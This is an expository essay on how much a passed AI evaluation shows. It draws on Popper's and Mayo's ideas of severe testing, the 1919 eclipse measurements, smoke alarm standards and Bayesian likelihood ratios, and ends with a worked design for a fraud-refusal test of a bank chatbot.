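# How much a passed evaluation shows when nearly every AI system passes it

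## Why a test that could hardly fail proves little

An AI evaluation runs an AI system on set tasks and scores the results to test a claim about the system. The claim might be that a chatbot refuses to help with crimes, that it can write working software, or that it knows too little biology to help anyone build a weapon. A *pass* is the result that people report as supporting the claim. On many evaluations, nearly every system now passes, so it is hard to say how much any one pass shows.

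How strongly a passed test supports a claim depends on how the test would probably have gone if the claim had been false. For example, a householder who wants to know whether a smoke alarm works might hang it in a room full of clean air for a week and hear nothing. A working alarm would stay silent, but so would an alarm with a dead battery, and so would an empty plastic case. The householder has learned that the alarm does not go off at random, but not whether it would detect a fire.

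### Popper, Adler and the eclipse

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known treatment of this problem. In *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced his interest in it to Vienna in 1919, where he worked with children in the clinics of Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

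Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of his theory and then counted it as further support, so the thousand cases may have been no sounder than the newest. To show how little such support is worth, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Sigmund Freud's theory also explains both, since the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. Popper could think of no human behaviour that a follower of either theory would have been unable to explain. He came to see this as a weakness of the theories, though their admirers considered it their great strength.

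He contrasted them with a measurement from the same year. Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun's edge should appear shifted slightly outwards. Astronomers could check this only during a total eclipse, by photographing the stars around the sun and comparing the plates with photographs of the same stars at night. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, wanted to distinguish three possibilities: no shift; a shift of 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), if light has weight and Newton's law holds; and a shift of 1.75 arcseconds, if Einstein was right. Their best plates, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98, with a probable error of 0.12, meaning that about half of all errors should be smaller than that. A second expedition, to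 the island of Principe, took its photographs through cloud and got 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. The Sobral figure is about two probable errors from Einstein's value and more than nine from Newton's.

Popper admitted in a footnote that about half the predicted bending of starlight follows from classical physics, if one treats light as a stream of particles. So if the astronomers had asked only whether starlight bends at all, Newton's law would have passed along with Einstein's, and the result would have favoured neither. The measurement was worth making because it was precise enough to distinguish Newton's value of 0.87 arcseconds from Einstein's 1.75. The Newtonian value was a *rival claim*, meaning a specific way in which the claim under test could be false. A test has to separate a claim from its most plausible rivals, and ruling out a rival that nobody holds adds little.

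Popper called predictions like Einstein's risky because, without the theory, people would have expected a different result, and that result would have refuted the theory. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. By extension, a *risky test* of an AI system is one that the system would probably fail if the claim about it were false.

A third set of plates from the 1919 eclipse, taken with another telescope at Sobral, gave 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value, and Dyson and his colleagues largely discounted it. This looks uncomfortably like Adler explaining away an awkward case, and later critics accused Eddington, an enthusiast for relativity, of bias. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, argued that the critics were mistaken. The decision was apparently Dyson's, and Dyson was sceptical of the theory. The telescope had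 lost focus during the eclipse and its star images were streaky. Assuming that the images were blurred but their scale was unchanged, the same plates gave about 1.5. A re-measurement in 1979 with modern equipment gave 1.55. Kennefick's argument is stronger than the critics', though he concedes that no reconstruction of such old decisions can be certain. It also matters that the astronomers printed the discordant figure beside the others, so any reader could see that one instrument had produced a result that would have counted against Einstein's theory.

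A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but real tests are seldom that conclusive, since an odd photograph may only mean that the telescope was faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, Popper held that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to overthrow a theory. Asking whether a test "could have failed" therefore usually means asking how probable failure was, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo measures with her notion of severity.

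### A loose claim and an easy test

Two different faults can make a pass worth little, and people often run them together.

Adler's claim was *loose*, meaning that it fit any result. A developer makes the same mistake by claiming that a chatbot "behaves responsibly" without saying what irresponsible behaviour would be. If the chatbot refuses a request, the refusal counts as responsible, but so would an answer, because the user might have had a good reason for asking. Popper compared this habit to that of soothsayers, who make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. More testing does not help, because ten thousand more conversations would just give ten thousand more confirmations, as each new patient gave Adler another.

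The householder's week of clean air was an *easy test*, one that a system passes whether or not the claim is true. The claim "This alarm will sound when the sofa starts to smoulder" is falsifiable, but only smoke from the sofa could have put it at risk. Asking whether a claim is falsifiable doesn't reveal whether the test was easy. Mayo's *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018) therefore moves the focus from the theory to the particular test. If agreement with a claim is very easy to find, Mayo argues, it is "bad evidence, no test". She quotes with approval the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had published fictitious data. The committee's rule was that researchers must design a study so that facts against their hypothesis have at least as good a chance of emerging as facts in its favour.

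An easy test can look the same as a hard one. Most smoke alarms have a test button, which the householder presses to hear a beep. According to First Alert Store's *Home Safety Tips*, a seller's page, the beep shows only that the battery and the horn work, and an expired sensor could still miss smoke. Aico, which makes alarms, says its own button simulates the effect of smoke, so pressing it also checks the sensor. If both descriptions are right, the same beep is decent evidence about the sensor in one alarm and no evidence about it in another. To tell which, the householder has to know whether the alarm would still beep with a dead sensor.

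A test may also be easy to pass because the measurement is too rough. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory had already tried to measure the bending of starlight at an eclipse in 1918. They were testing the same precise prediction, but Dyson and colleagues judged from the preliminary account that the likely error was too large to separate the three alternatives. A result that agreed with Einstein's prediction would have meant little, because it would probably have agreed with Newton's too.

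Psychologists have encountered both faults in their own field. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler examined theories with free parameters, which are numbers a researcher can adjust until the theory matches the data. They argued that a close match should not persuade readers until they know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether other results were likely. Critics offered six counterexamples, including the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that cases like Kepler's met their standard, because anyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theory. They found flaws in the three examples from psychology.

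A loose claim needs to be rewritten until some result would count against it, and an easy test needs to be replaced with one that would catch the fault in question. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tries to provide such a test for algorithms that make predictions about people or events. It treats "this algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict" as a hypothesis, and designs a test that would very probably catch an algorithm that violates it.

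Smoke alarms had a similar problem. American alarms have long had to respond to smoke from a smouldering cotton wick in a small chamber, but one alarm can pass even if it needs eight times as much dimming of the light per foot as another. The older standard also included room fires, but burning polyurethane foam, a major fuel in upholstered furniture, gives off different smoke. A new standard in 2015 therefore added foam fires and a cooking test, in which the alarm must not go off too readily while two hamburgers broil under an electric element. Cleary (2016), in *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, tested 45 models from seven manufacturers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the cotton-smoke chamber, their sensitivities covered nearly the whole permitted range. Cleary concluded that none of the 45 would be likely to meet the new requirements,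 and that three came closest. Alarms that passed the older standard could still differ greatly, and their passes had not shown that any of them could handle both foam fires and cooking.

### What counts as a pass in an AI evaluation

An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety evaluations into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine what people can do with the model. To judge what a pass shows, it helps to group them by the claim being tested and the result that would support it.

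A *capability test* is used to support the claim that a system can do some kind of work. The evaluator sets problems, often a fixed list known as a benchmark. The system's *score* is the share it gets right, and a high score counts as a pass. One rival claim is that the system met the questions during training and is partly remembering the answers. Another is that its developer tuned it to this test at the expense of other things. CSET warns of both. The score alone does not show whether a system understands the subject or has already seen the questions.

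Tests of *safe behaviour* support claims about what a system does when someone asks for something it should not provide. The evaluator sends harmful requests or tries to trick the system past its safeguards, which is called red-teaming, and a high rate of refusal counts as a pass. Suppose a system refuses all of a hundred requests that state their criminal purpose outright. That result doesn't distinguish a system that recognises harmful intent from one that refuses only blunt requests and would help anyone who phrased them politely, or from one that refuses everything, even requests for recipes. An alarm that never stops sounding would likewise pass every fire test, so the smoke alarm standard includes a test with cooking hamburgers, which should not set off the alarm. Evaluators can catch an AI system that refuses everything by mixing in harmless requests that a good system should answer.

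In a *dangerous-capability test*, which checks whether a system could, for instance, help someone plan a biological attack, a low score counts as a pass. Evaluators call the step from a low score to "it lacks this ability" a rule-out. But almost anything that goes wrong in such a test also pushes towards a pass, including confusing instructions, missing tools, a crashed program or weak *elicitation* (the effort to draw out the system's best work). Developers have every reason to find such mistakes in an ordinary capability test, where they make the product look worse, but less reason in a dangerous-capability test, where they make it look safer. A low score is therefore reassuring only if a system that had the ability would have scored high on the same test.

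Even a risky test supports only claims close to what it measured. Evaluators can't carry out a biological attack to see whether an AI system helps, so they measure stand-ins, such as whether the system gives accurate laboratory information or shortens the time volunteers need to write a plan. CSET points out that someone who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out. The alarms are a modest example of the same gap. In a later study, NIST researchers cooked in a mock kitchen with four alarm models that had passed a newer edition of the standard and six that met only the previous one. The hamburger test is meant to reduce nuisance alarms from cooking, but the newer models as a group were not clearly better at avoiding them during the cooking the researchers chose.

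### Three questions for any reported pass

How much a pass shows depends on what a bad system would have scored. "Bad" here means having a specific fault, such as an alarm with a dead battery, a chatbot that gives way to polite requests, or a model that has memorised the answers. If a system with the fault would have got the same result, the pass doesn't distinguish a good system from a bad one, however large the test or high the score. If it would probably have done much worse, the pass is real evidence that the tested system doesn't have the fault. A reader can often make a rough guess from the published tasks alone, and an evaluator can get a better estimate by running the test on a system known to have the fault.

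The *pass rate* is the share of tested systems that pass. A rate near 100 per cent can mean that the systems are good or that the test could not have detected a fault. Suppose every smoke alarm in a shop passes a test. If the alarms had to sound when the room filled with smoke, the shop may well stock good alarms, because a dead one would have failed. If they only had to stay quiet in clean air, a dead alarm would have passed too, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a fire. Evaluators call a test *saturated* when the best systems all score near the top and the differences between them are lost in statistical noise, but a saturated test may be of either kind. It helps to find out whether any system has ever failed, and whether those that failed had the fault the test is supposed to find.

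**What would the developer have said if the system had failed?** Some tests put a claim at risk only on paper, because the developer would have dismissed a bad result by calling the questions unrealistic or the scoring broken. Such complaints are sometimes fair, as with the out-of-focus telescope at Sobral. But if the developer had an excuse for every possible failure, no result could have counted against its claim, just as no case could count against Adler's theory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers to state, at a minimum, what results or other evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion. For example, a developer that cites low scores on easy tests to show that its model falls below a risk threshold must say which combination of results would have put the model above it.

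## How to calculate what a pass is worth

An evaluator who knows how often safe and unsafe systems pass a test can calculate how much a single pass should change anyone's opinion of a system. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, meaning that they would help some users commit crimes. If 99 per cent of the safe systems and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones pass Test A, then 891 safe systems and 95 unsafe ones pass, for a total of 986. Unsafe systems make up 9.6 per cent of those that pass, compared with 10 per cent of all the systems, so a customer who chooses a system that passed is only slightly less likely to get an unsafe one than a customer who chooses at random.

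Failing test A is stronger evidence than passing it. Only 14 systems fail, nine safe and five unsafe, so a failure raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 10 per cent to 36 per cent.

Test B also passes 99 per cent of the safe systems, but it passes only 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. Of the 911 systems that now pass, 20 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Of the 89 that fail, 80 are unsafe. Safe systems pass both tests at the same rate, so a pass on test B is worth more only because far fewer unsafe systems pass it.

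### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any numbers. The probability that a system is safe, given that it has passed, is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

The vertical bar means "given", and P(safe) is the *prior*, the probability that the system is safe before anyone sees the result. The equation for an unsafe system has the same form and the same bottom line. Dividing one by the other therefore removes P(pass):

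$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

The left side is the odds, after the pass, that the system is safe. The right side is the odds before the pass multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a pass if the claim is true divided by the probability of a pass if the rival claim is true. For test A the ratio is 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 9.4 to 1. For test B it is 0.99/0.20, or 4.95, so the same odds become about 45 to 1.

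A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* applies this reasoning to statistical models: if two competing models predict the data equally well, the data cannot help anyone choose between them. The householder's smoke alarm staying silent for a week in clean air had a ratio of about 1.

A failure has its own likelihood ratio. An unsafe system is five times as likely as a safe one to fail test A (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent), and 80 times as likely to fail test B. So a test can be fairly informative when a system fails it, even if a pass is almost useless as evidence.

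The pass rate of safe systems cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio of a pass cannot exceed 1 divided by the pass rate of unsafe systems. For test A, that limit is 1.05. Making the test harder for safe and unsafe systems alike would not raise the ratio. If only 50 per cent of safe systems and 48 per cent of unsafe ones passed, the ratio would still be 1.04.

### The same pass rate from two different tests

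In practice, the evaluator doesn't know which systems are unsafe. The evaluator sees that 98.6 per cent of systems pass test A. But test B would produce the same pass rate in a population with only five unsafe systems in 1,000, because about 985 of the 995 safe systems would pass, along with one of the five unsafe ones.

| Test and population | Pass rate | Unsafe share among systems that pass | Unsafe share among systems that fail |
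|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, 100 unsafe in 1,000 | 98.6% | 9.6% | 36% |
| Test B, 100 unsafe in 1,000 | 91.1% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Test B, 5 unsafe in 1,000 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 29% |

A little algebra shows why the pass rate cannot settle which test one has. Write *u* for the share of systems that are unsafe and *m* for the share of unsafe systems that pass. If 99 per cent of safe systems pass, then

$$\text{pass rate} = 0.99 - u \times (0.99 - m)$$

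A pass rate of 98.6 per cent tells us only that the product *u* × (0.99 − *m*) is 0.004. That product is 0.1 × 0.04 for Test A, where many systems are unsafe and the test stops few of them, and about 0.005 × 0.79 for Test B, where very few are unsafe and the test stops most of them. The pass rate would also be the same if 80 per cent of systems were unsafe and 98.5 per cent of the unsafe ones passed.

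Testing more systems of the same kind would only make the estimate of the pass rate more precise. The evaluator needs another way to estimate one of the two unknowns. Usually *m* is easier to estimate, by running the test on systems known to have the fault.

### How much a pass/fail result can teach on average

A high pass rate does limit what an evaluator can expect to learn from testing one more system. Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*, in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a system passes with probability *p*, the entropy of its result is

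$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 99 per cent, this is about 0.08 bits, because anyone who guessed "pass" every time would nearly always be right.

The expected information about the claim is the average amount by which the result reduces uncertainty about whether the system is safe. Information theory gives the same figure if one turns the question round and asks how much knowing that the system is safe or unsafe would reduce uncertainty about its result:

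$$\text{expected information} = H(\text{result}) - H(\text{result} \mid \text{safe or unsafe})$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the result that remains once we know whether the system is safe. It cannot be negative, so the expected information cannot exceed the entropy of the result. A pass/fail test with a 99 per cent pass rate therefore provides at most about 0.08 bits on average, however well its designers chose the questions.

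That average combines two very different values. Suppose a perfect test passes every safe system and fails every unsafe one, and that 1 per cent of systems are unsafe. A pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 99 per cent to 100, which is worth about 0.015 bits. A failure raises the probability that it is unsafe from 1 per cent to 100, which is worth 6.6 bits. The average is only 0.08 bits because failures are so rare. Such a test is well worth keeping despite its low average, since it finds every unsafe system.

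Most tests fall well short of the limit. If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, the evaluator starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a given system is safe. On average, test A removes 0.005 bits of that and test B removes 0.29. If only five of the 1,000 are unsafe, test B removes just 0.02 bits on average, even though the test is just as good, because there were less than 0.05 bits to remove. A low average can therefore mean that the test is poor or that there was little uncertainty to remove. The evaluator can't tell which from the pass rate, which also doesn't distinguish test A from test B.

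This limit applies only to the bare result, and an evaluator who also keeps the score and the individual answers may learn much more. A hundred yes/no answers can have an entropy of up to 100 bits, though most of that may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests, 80 blunt and 20 polite, and a system passes if it refuses at least 85. A safe system complies with one request in a hundred on average. A faulty system refuses all the blunt requests but only half of the polite ones, so it typically refuses about 90. Both kinds of system pass more than 99 per cent of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. But if a safe system's errors on different requests are independent, it has less than one chance in a million of making ten or more. A score of 90 would therefore be close to conclusive evidence of the fault, and the list of requests the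 system failed to refuse would show what the fault was.

### Popper's measure of severity

Popper wanted to put a number on how severely a result tests a theory. In notes at the end of *Conjectures and Refutations* he compared the probability of the result given the theory and background knowledge with its probability given background knowledge alone. In its simplest form the measure is

$$\frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)}$$

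where *e* is the result, *h* the theory and *b* the background knowledge. (Another version divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum, and ranks results in the same order.) The eclipse measurement, Popper's model of a risky test, does well by this standard.

Popper's measure does less well on AI systems. If the background knowledge includes how many systems are unsafe, the denominator is the pass rate. Test A gets 0.99/0.986, or 1.004, when 100 systems in 1,000 are unsafe. Test B gets the same 1.004 when five are unsafe. Popper's measure fails to separate the two cases for the same reason that the pass rate does.

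Popper had universal theories in mind, and he held that their probability is zero, as Mayo points out in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*. When a theory is that improbable, a result has practically the same probability whether we assume the background alone or also assume the theory is false, so Popper's ratio becomes the likelihood ratio. But "this system is safe" might start at 90 per cent. Even a perfect test would then give a Popper ratio of only 1/0.9, or 1.11, because a claim that is already probable has little room to become more so. The likelihood ratio suits an evaluator better because it does not shrink when the claim was plausible beforehand.

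A claim can also score well on Popper's ratio when nobody has tested parts of it. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* *(2013)* gives the example of eclipse data on the bending of starlight. On a ratio measure of this kind, the data support "Einstein's theory is true and the water at Fukushima has acceptable levels of radiation" just as strongly as they support Einstein's theory alone. A developer whose system passes a test of refusals could similarly claim that it "refuses harmful requests and protects users' data".

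Popper knew that the formula was incomplete. *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (Mayo, 2006) quotes a passage in which he wrote that his formal measures count as degrees of corroboration only if the data come from sincere efforts to overthrow the theory, and that no formula could capture sincerity. But a sincere evaluator can still choose a useless test.

### Mayo's requirement

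Mayo looks at what the test could have found, whatever the tester's state of mind. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) restates her requirement that, for data to support a claim, the claim must agree with the data and must have had a high probability of not passing so well if it were false. That probability is the *severity* with which the claim has passed.

On a pass/fail test, the severity of a pass is the share of unsafe systems that would have failed, which does not depend on how many unsafe systems there are. It is 5 per cent for test A and 80 per cent for test B. When nearly every safe system passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass rises with severity, from about 20 at a severity of 95 per cent to about 100 at 99 per cent.

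When an evaluation produces a score, severity depends on the score the system got. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of the 1996 book in which Mayo developed the idea, describes severity as the probability that the same procedure would have produced a worse fit than the observed one if the claim were false. A pass therefore has high severity if the score is far above anything a faulty system is likely to reach, but may have low severity if the system barely passed.

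Severity also depends on the claim, and the same result can test one claim severely and another weakly. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, work through an example of Mayo's about a leaking cooling system. The water should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an ecological emergency. Engineers take 100 measurements, which average 152 with a standard error of one degree. If the true temperature were 150, there would be about a 98 per cent chance of a lower average, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. If the true temperature were 153, there would be only a 16 per cent chance of an average of 152 or less. The claim that the water is above 153 therefore passes with a severity of 0.16, and the engineers do not have good evidence of an emergency.

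Both parts of the requirement are necessary. Suppose a test passes 20 per cent of unsafe systems and 25 per cent of safe ones. An unsafe system would probably have failed, so the severity is 80 per cent, as on test B. But a safe system would probably have failed too, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. Whether a pass on this test meets Mayo's requirement depends on how strictly one reads "agrees with the data". Mayo and her collaborator Aris Spanos require only that the data be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and this test just meets that condition. The likelihood ratio shows that the pass is weak evidence of safety, so an evaluator should report how often good systems pass as well as how often faulty ones fail.

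### What "if the claim is false" means

The calculations so far have used a single pass rate for all unsafe systems, either 95 or 20 per cent, but real systems can be unsafe in many ways. Suppose that 90 of the 100 unsafe systems give way only to polite requests, and that all 90 pass test A. The other ten sometimes answer even blunt requests, and five of them pass, for a total of 95 passes. If the sizes of the two groups were reversed, only 55 unsafe systems would pass the same test, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.04 to 1.8.

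This is awkward for *Bayesians*, who express uncertainty about a claim as a probability and revise it by Bayes' rule. To calculate how likely an unsafe system is to pass when its fault is unspecified, they must give every possible fault a weight and a pass rate, including faults nobody has thought of. Philosophers call these leftover possibilities the *catchall*. Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, argues that scientists rarely have a complete list of possibilities, and that assigning a probability to the catchall would mean predicting the future course of science.

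Her alternative is to test for one error at a time. A throat swab can show whether a patient has strep without the doctor assigning probabilities to all the other causes of a sore throat. Similarly, an evaluator can say that test A has a severity of 50 per cent against systems that sometimes answer blunt requests and zero against systems that give way only to polite ones. These figures are more useful than the average of 5 per cent, and they do not change with the mix of faults. But each figure applies to only one fault, so even a severity of 99 per cent against both would not show that a system was safe, because it might have some other fault.

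Bayesians can also compare a claim with one specific rival, and many do. Mayo objects in her 2025 paper that the rival may be easy to refute. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite likelihood ratio, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90 per cent rather than 30. Likewise, a single refusal favours "this system refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests" over "it never refuses" by an infinite likelihood ratio.

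Van Dongen and colleagues had used the same swan example to argue the opposite, that a test's stringency depends on the alternative. One swan is enough to separate "90 per cent are white" from "all are black", but separating it from "fewer than 80 per cent are white" takes a large sample. They object that Mayo's formal requirement leaves out this comparison. But Mayo also advises naming the particular error, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both arguments imply that an evaluator should calculate the ratio or the severity against the most plausible alternative that the test might fail to exclude.

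### Howson's objection about rare conditions

In 1997 the philosopher Colin Howson criticised severity on different grounds. He argued that a claim can pass a test, however severe, and still be almost certainly false if claims of that kind are rarely true. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews the dispute with a simplified version of Howson's example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the person is ill. Someone chosen at random tests positive. Only 5 per cent of healthy people would test positive, so the claim "this person is ill" seems to have passed with a severity of 95 per cent. But a group of 1,000 people would produce about one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance that this person is ill is only about 2 per cent.

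The same can happen with AI systems. Suppose only one system in 1,000 has safeguards that could withstand a month of attacks by experts. Suppose also that 95 per cent of those systems pass a short test, as do 5 per cent of the rest. About 98 per cent of the systems that pass would then have safeguards that fail within a month of such attacks.

The likelihood ratio in both cases is 19, which is good evidence by a Bayesian's standards too. The pass raised the probability of the claim nineteenfold, but the probability is still low because it started at one in 1,000. The pass in Howson's example is therefore strong evidence, but strong evidence may not be enough to make a very improbable claim believable. We can't tell from severity alone when this has happened.

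Mayo's most direct answer is that her method was not meant for this case. If someone is drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, that rate is an ordinary frequency and she accepts using it. Severity is for claims that have no such frequency, as she thinks is usual in science. Dethier thinks she is right about this, and finds the same distinction in the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher and in modern textbooks.

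Mayo also disputed what a positive result supports, using numbers close to those of breast cancer screening. An abnormal result is practically certain if a woman has cancer, but has only a 1 per cent probability if her breasts are free of disease. Benign conditions, however, may often produce abnormal results. The result therefore severely tests the claim that she has some breast condition, but not the claim that she has cancer. If five women in 10,000 have cancer and the rest are free of disease, as the objection supposes, the chance of cancer after an abnormal result is still only about 5 per cent. Mayo protested that a Bayesian laboratory would therefore declare every woman healthy, whatever her result.

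That last step is unfair to Bayesians. The chance of cancer has risen from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent, and a doctor may well order a scan at 5 per cent because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan. Her point about benign conditions is sounder and is easy to apply to AI. A failed test may be good evidence that something is wrong with a system without showing that the fault is the dangerous one.

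Mayo's other reply is that a high probability may reflect very little testing. Her example is a student, Isaac, whose school wants to know whether he is ready for college. In her 2006 version, he comes from a wealthy suburb where 95 per cent of students are ready. Suppose he gets a low score that 20 per cent of ready students and 80 per cent of unready students get. By the calculation, he is still 83 per cent likely to be ready, although his score is evidence that he is not. Test A has a milder form of the same problem. A system that passes it is 90.4 per cent likely to be safe, but it was already 90 per cent likely to be safe before the test.

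Dethier discusses the reverse case, in which Isaac now lives in Fewready, an imaginary town where one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a test with a 5 per cent error rate, but the calculation gives him only a 2 per cent chance of being ready, so there was hardly any point in his taking the test. Dethier finds this disturbing, particularly because an American's address is often a proxy for race. But he doubts that the example would persuade a committed Bayesian, who can reply that Bayes' rule is a kind of logic and that bad premises are not a fault in the rule.

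Peter Achinstein makes a more modest version of Howson's point. He accepts that severity measures something, but does not see how passing a severe test gives anyone a good reason to believe a claim unless the claim is also probable. Dethier responds with the example of a lottery. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be 99.99 per cent sure of having lost, but would be just as sure if the ticket had won. Many philosophers would say that this person does not *know* that the ticket has lost, because the belief does not respond to the facts. Severity measures that kind of responsiveness, which people want even if it is not the probability of the claim.

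### What the dispute means for an evaluator

For most evaluations, the two schools give the same practical advice. Both would replace test A with test B, and both need to know how often systems with a specific fault would pass. Van Dongen and colleagues propose judging a planned test by how strong its evidence is expected to be, whether for or against a claim. They measure this by the expected absolute logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, which for a simple pair of claims is the likelihood ratio. By this measure, test B scores about 29 times as high as test A on the original 1,000 systems.

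A test is stronger when the prediction is more specific. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a correct forecast of rain in Turin on the third, fourth and seventh of next month is much more impressive than a correct forecast of rain on three days that month. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days from a 30-day month, and any of them would fulfil the vaguer forecast. An evaluator can apply this by predicting which requests a faulty system would answer, as well as how many.

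The schools disagree about results that someone has selected. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20 per cent chance of passing test B each time, independently of earlier attempts, and its developer tries up to ten times and publishes the first pass. The chance of at least one pass is 89 per cent, so the severity of the published pass is only 11 per cent. A Bayesian who thought the developer had tried only once would give the pass a likelihood ratio of 4.95, but one who knew about the other attempts would give it about 1.1 and agree with Mayo that it was nearly worthless.

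Even when the developer publishes everything, experts disagree about how to interpret a result if the evaluator kept adding trials until the total looked good. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayes factor is the same as if the evaluator had fixed the number of trials beforehand, because it depends only on how probable the observed data are under each claim. Mayo counts the stopping rule against the result, because such a procedure may have a good chance of producing a favourable total for a faulty system. She recommends reporting severity alongside any Bayes factor. Fixing the number of trials in advance avoids the problem and produces a result both sides can use.

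They also disagree about what to do with base rates, and the right choice depends largely on the job. A website that screens thousands of uploaded models, and knows from past inspections that about one in 1,000 contains malicious code, is in the position of Howson's doctor and should use the base rate. Mayo would agree. Someone judging a new system from a leading developer is closer to Isaac's position, because nobody drew the system at random and it is unclear whether to compare it with the developer's earlier systems, systems of similar ability or all systems now on sale.

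In that situation an evaluator can publish how often safe and unsafe systems pass, and let readers apply their own priors. If a reader thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the system was unsafe, a pass on test B should lower that to 0.2 per cent. A prior of 10 per cent should fall to 2.2 per cent, and a prior of 50 per cent to 17 per cent. A pass on test A would lower the same three priors only to 0.96, 9.6 and 49 per cent.

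## Deciding in advance what would count as failure

All of these calculations require a stated claim that a system could fail to meet. "The model is safe" is as vague as the earlier claim that a chatbot "behaves responsibly", because a developer can make either fit almost any reply. The evaluator therefore has to define "safe" before the results are in.

### From "the model is safe" to a number

Suppose a bank is about to give its customers a chatbot, the developer says it is safe, and the evaluator is worried about fraud.

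The evaluator first has to specify the system and the conditions. "The model" could mean the model alone, or the model with the bank's instructions and a filter that screens its replies. Customers will use the second, so the claim becomes "the chatbot released on 1 March, with its filter on, refuses to help with fraud".

The evaluator next states the rival claim, which here is that the chatbot refuses only blunt requests. To test it, the evaluator writes 200 new requests, all polite and all with a plausible excuse. Two graders, who don't know which system wrote each reply, count the replies that a fraudster could use. They work from a written definition of "could use", with examples, because otherwise the grading would be vague even if the claim were precise.

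The developer expects the chatbot to give usable help with no more than 2 per cent of such requests. The evaluator would be alarmed by 10 per cent. Out of 200 requests, those rates would mean about four and 20 usable replies respectively, so they agree to count ten or more usable replies as a failure. If the replies are independent, a chatbot with a true rate of 2 per cent would fail less than 1 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 10 per cent would pass about 0.4 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 5 per cent, it would pass about 45 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 10 per cent, but not that it is as low as 2 per cent.

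A chatbot that refuses everything would also pass, so the developer adds a prediction that the chatbot will answer at least 190 of 200 harmless banking questions. The two also agree that if the chatbot fails, the developer will publish the result and delay the release until a repaired chatbot has passed with 200 fresh requests. Without that agreement, the developer could accept the result and still deny that it mattered.

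The finished claim is much narrower than "the model is safe". It doesn't cover weapons or a fraudster who keeps rewording a request, and each of those would need its own prediction.

### Why a narrow prediction earns more credit

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, noticed that more precise experiments make theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology. A theory in physics usually predicts a number, so a more precise measurement leaves fewer results that are consistent with it. A theory in psychology usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and a more precise experiment is more likely to find such a difference.

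This happens because two groups of people are almost never exactly equal on anything. Meehl gave the example of two seemingly unrelated variables, how fast schoolchildren name colours and their fathers' religion. Religion varies with social class, and class with vocabulary, so children from different religious groups are bound to differ slightly in speed. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 final-year high-school students in Minnesota, covering 45 variables such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91 per cent of the pairs of variables.

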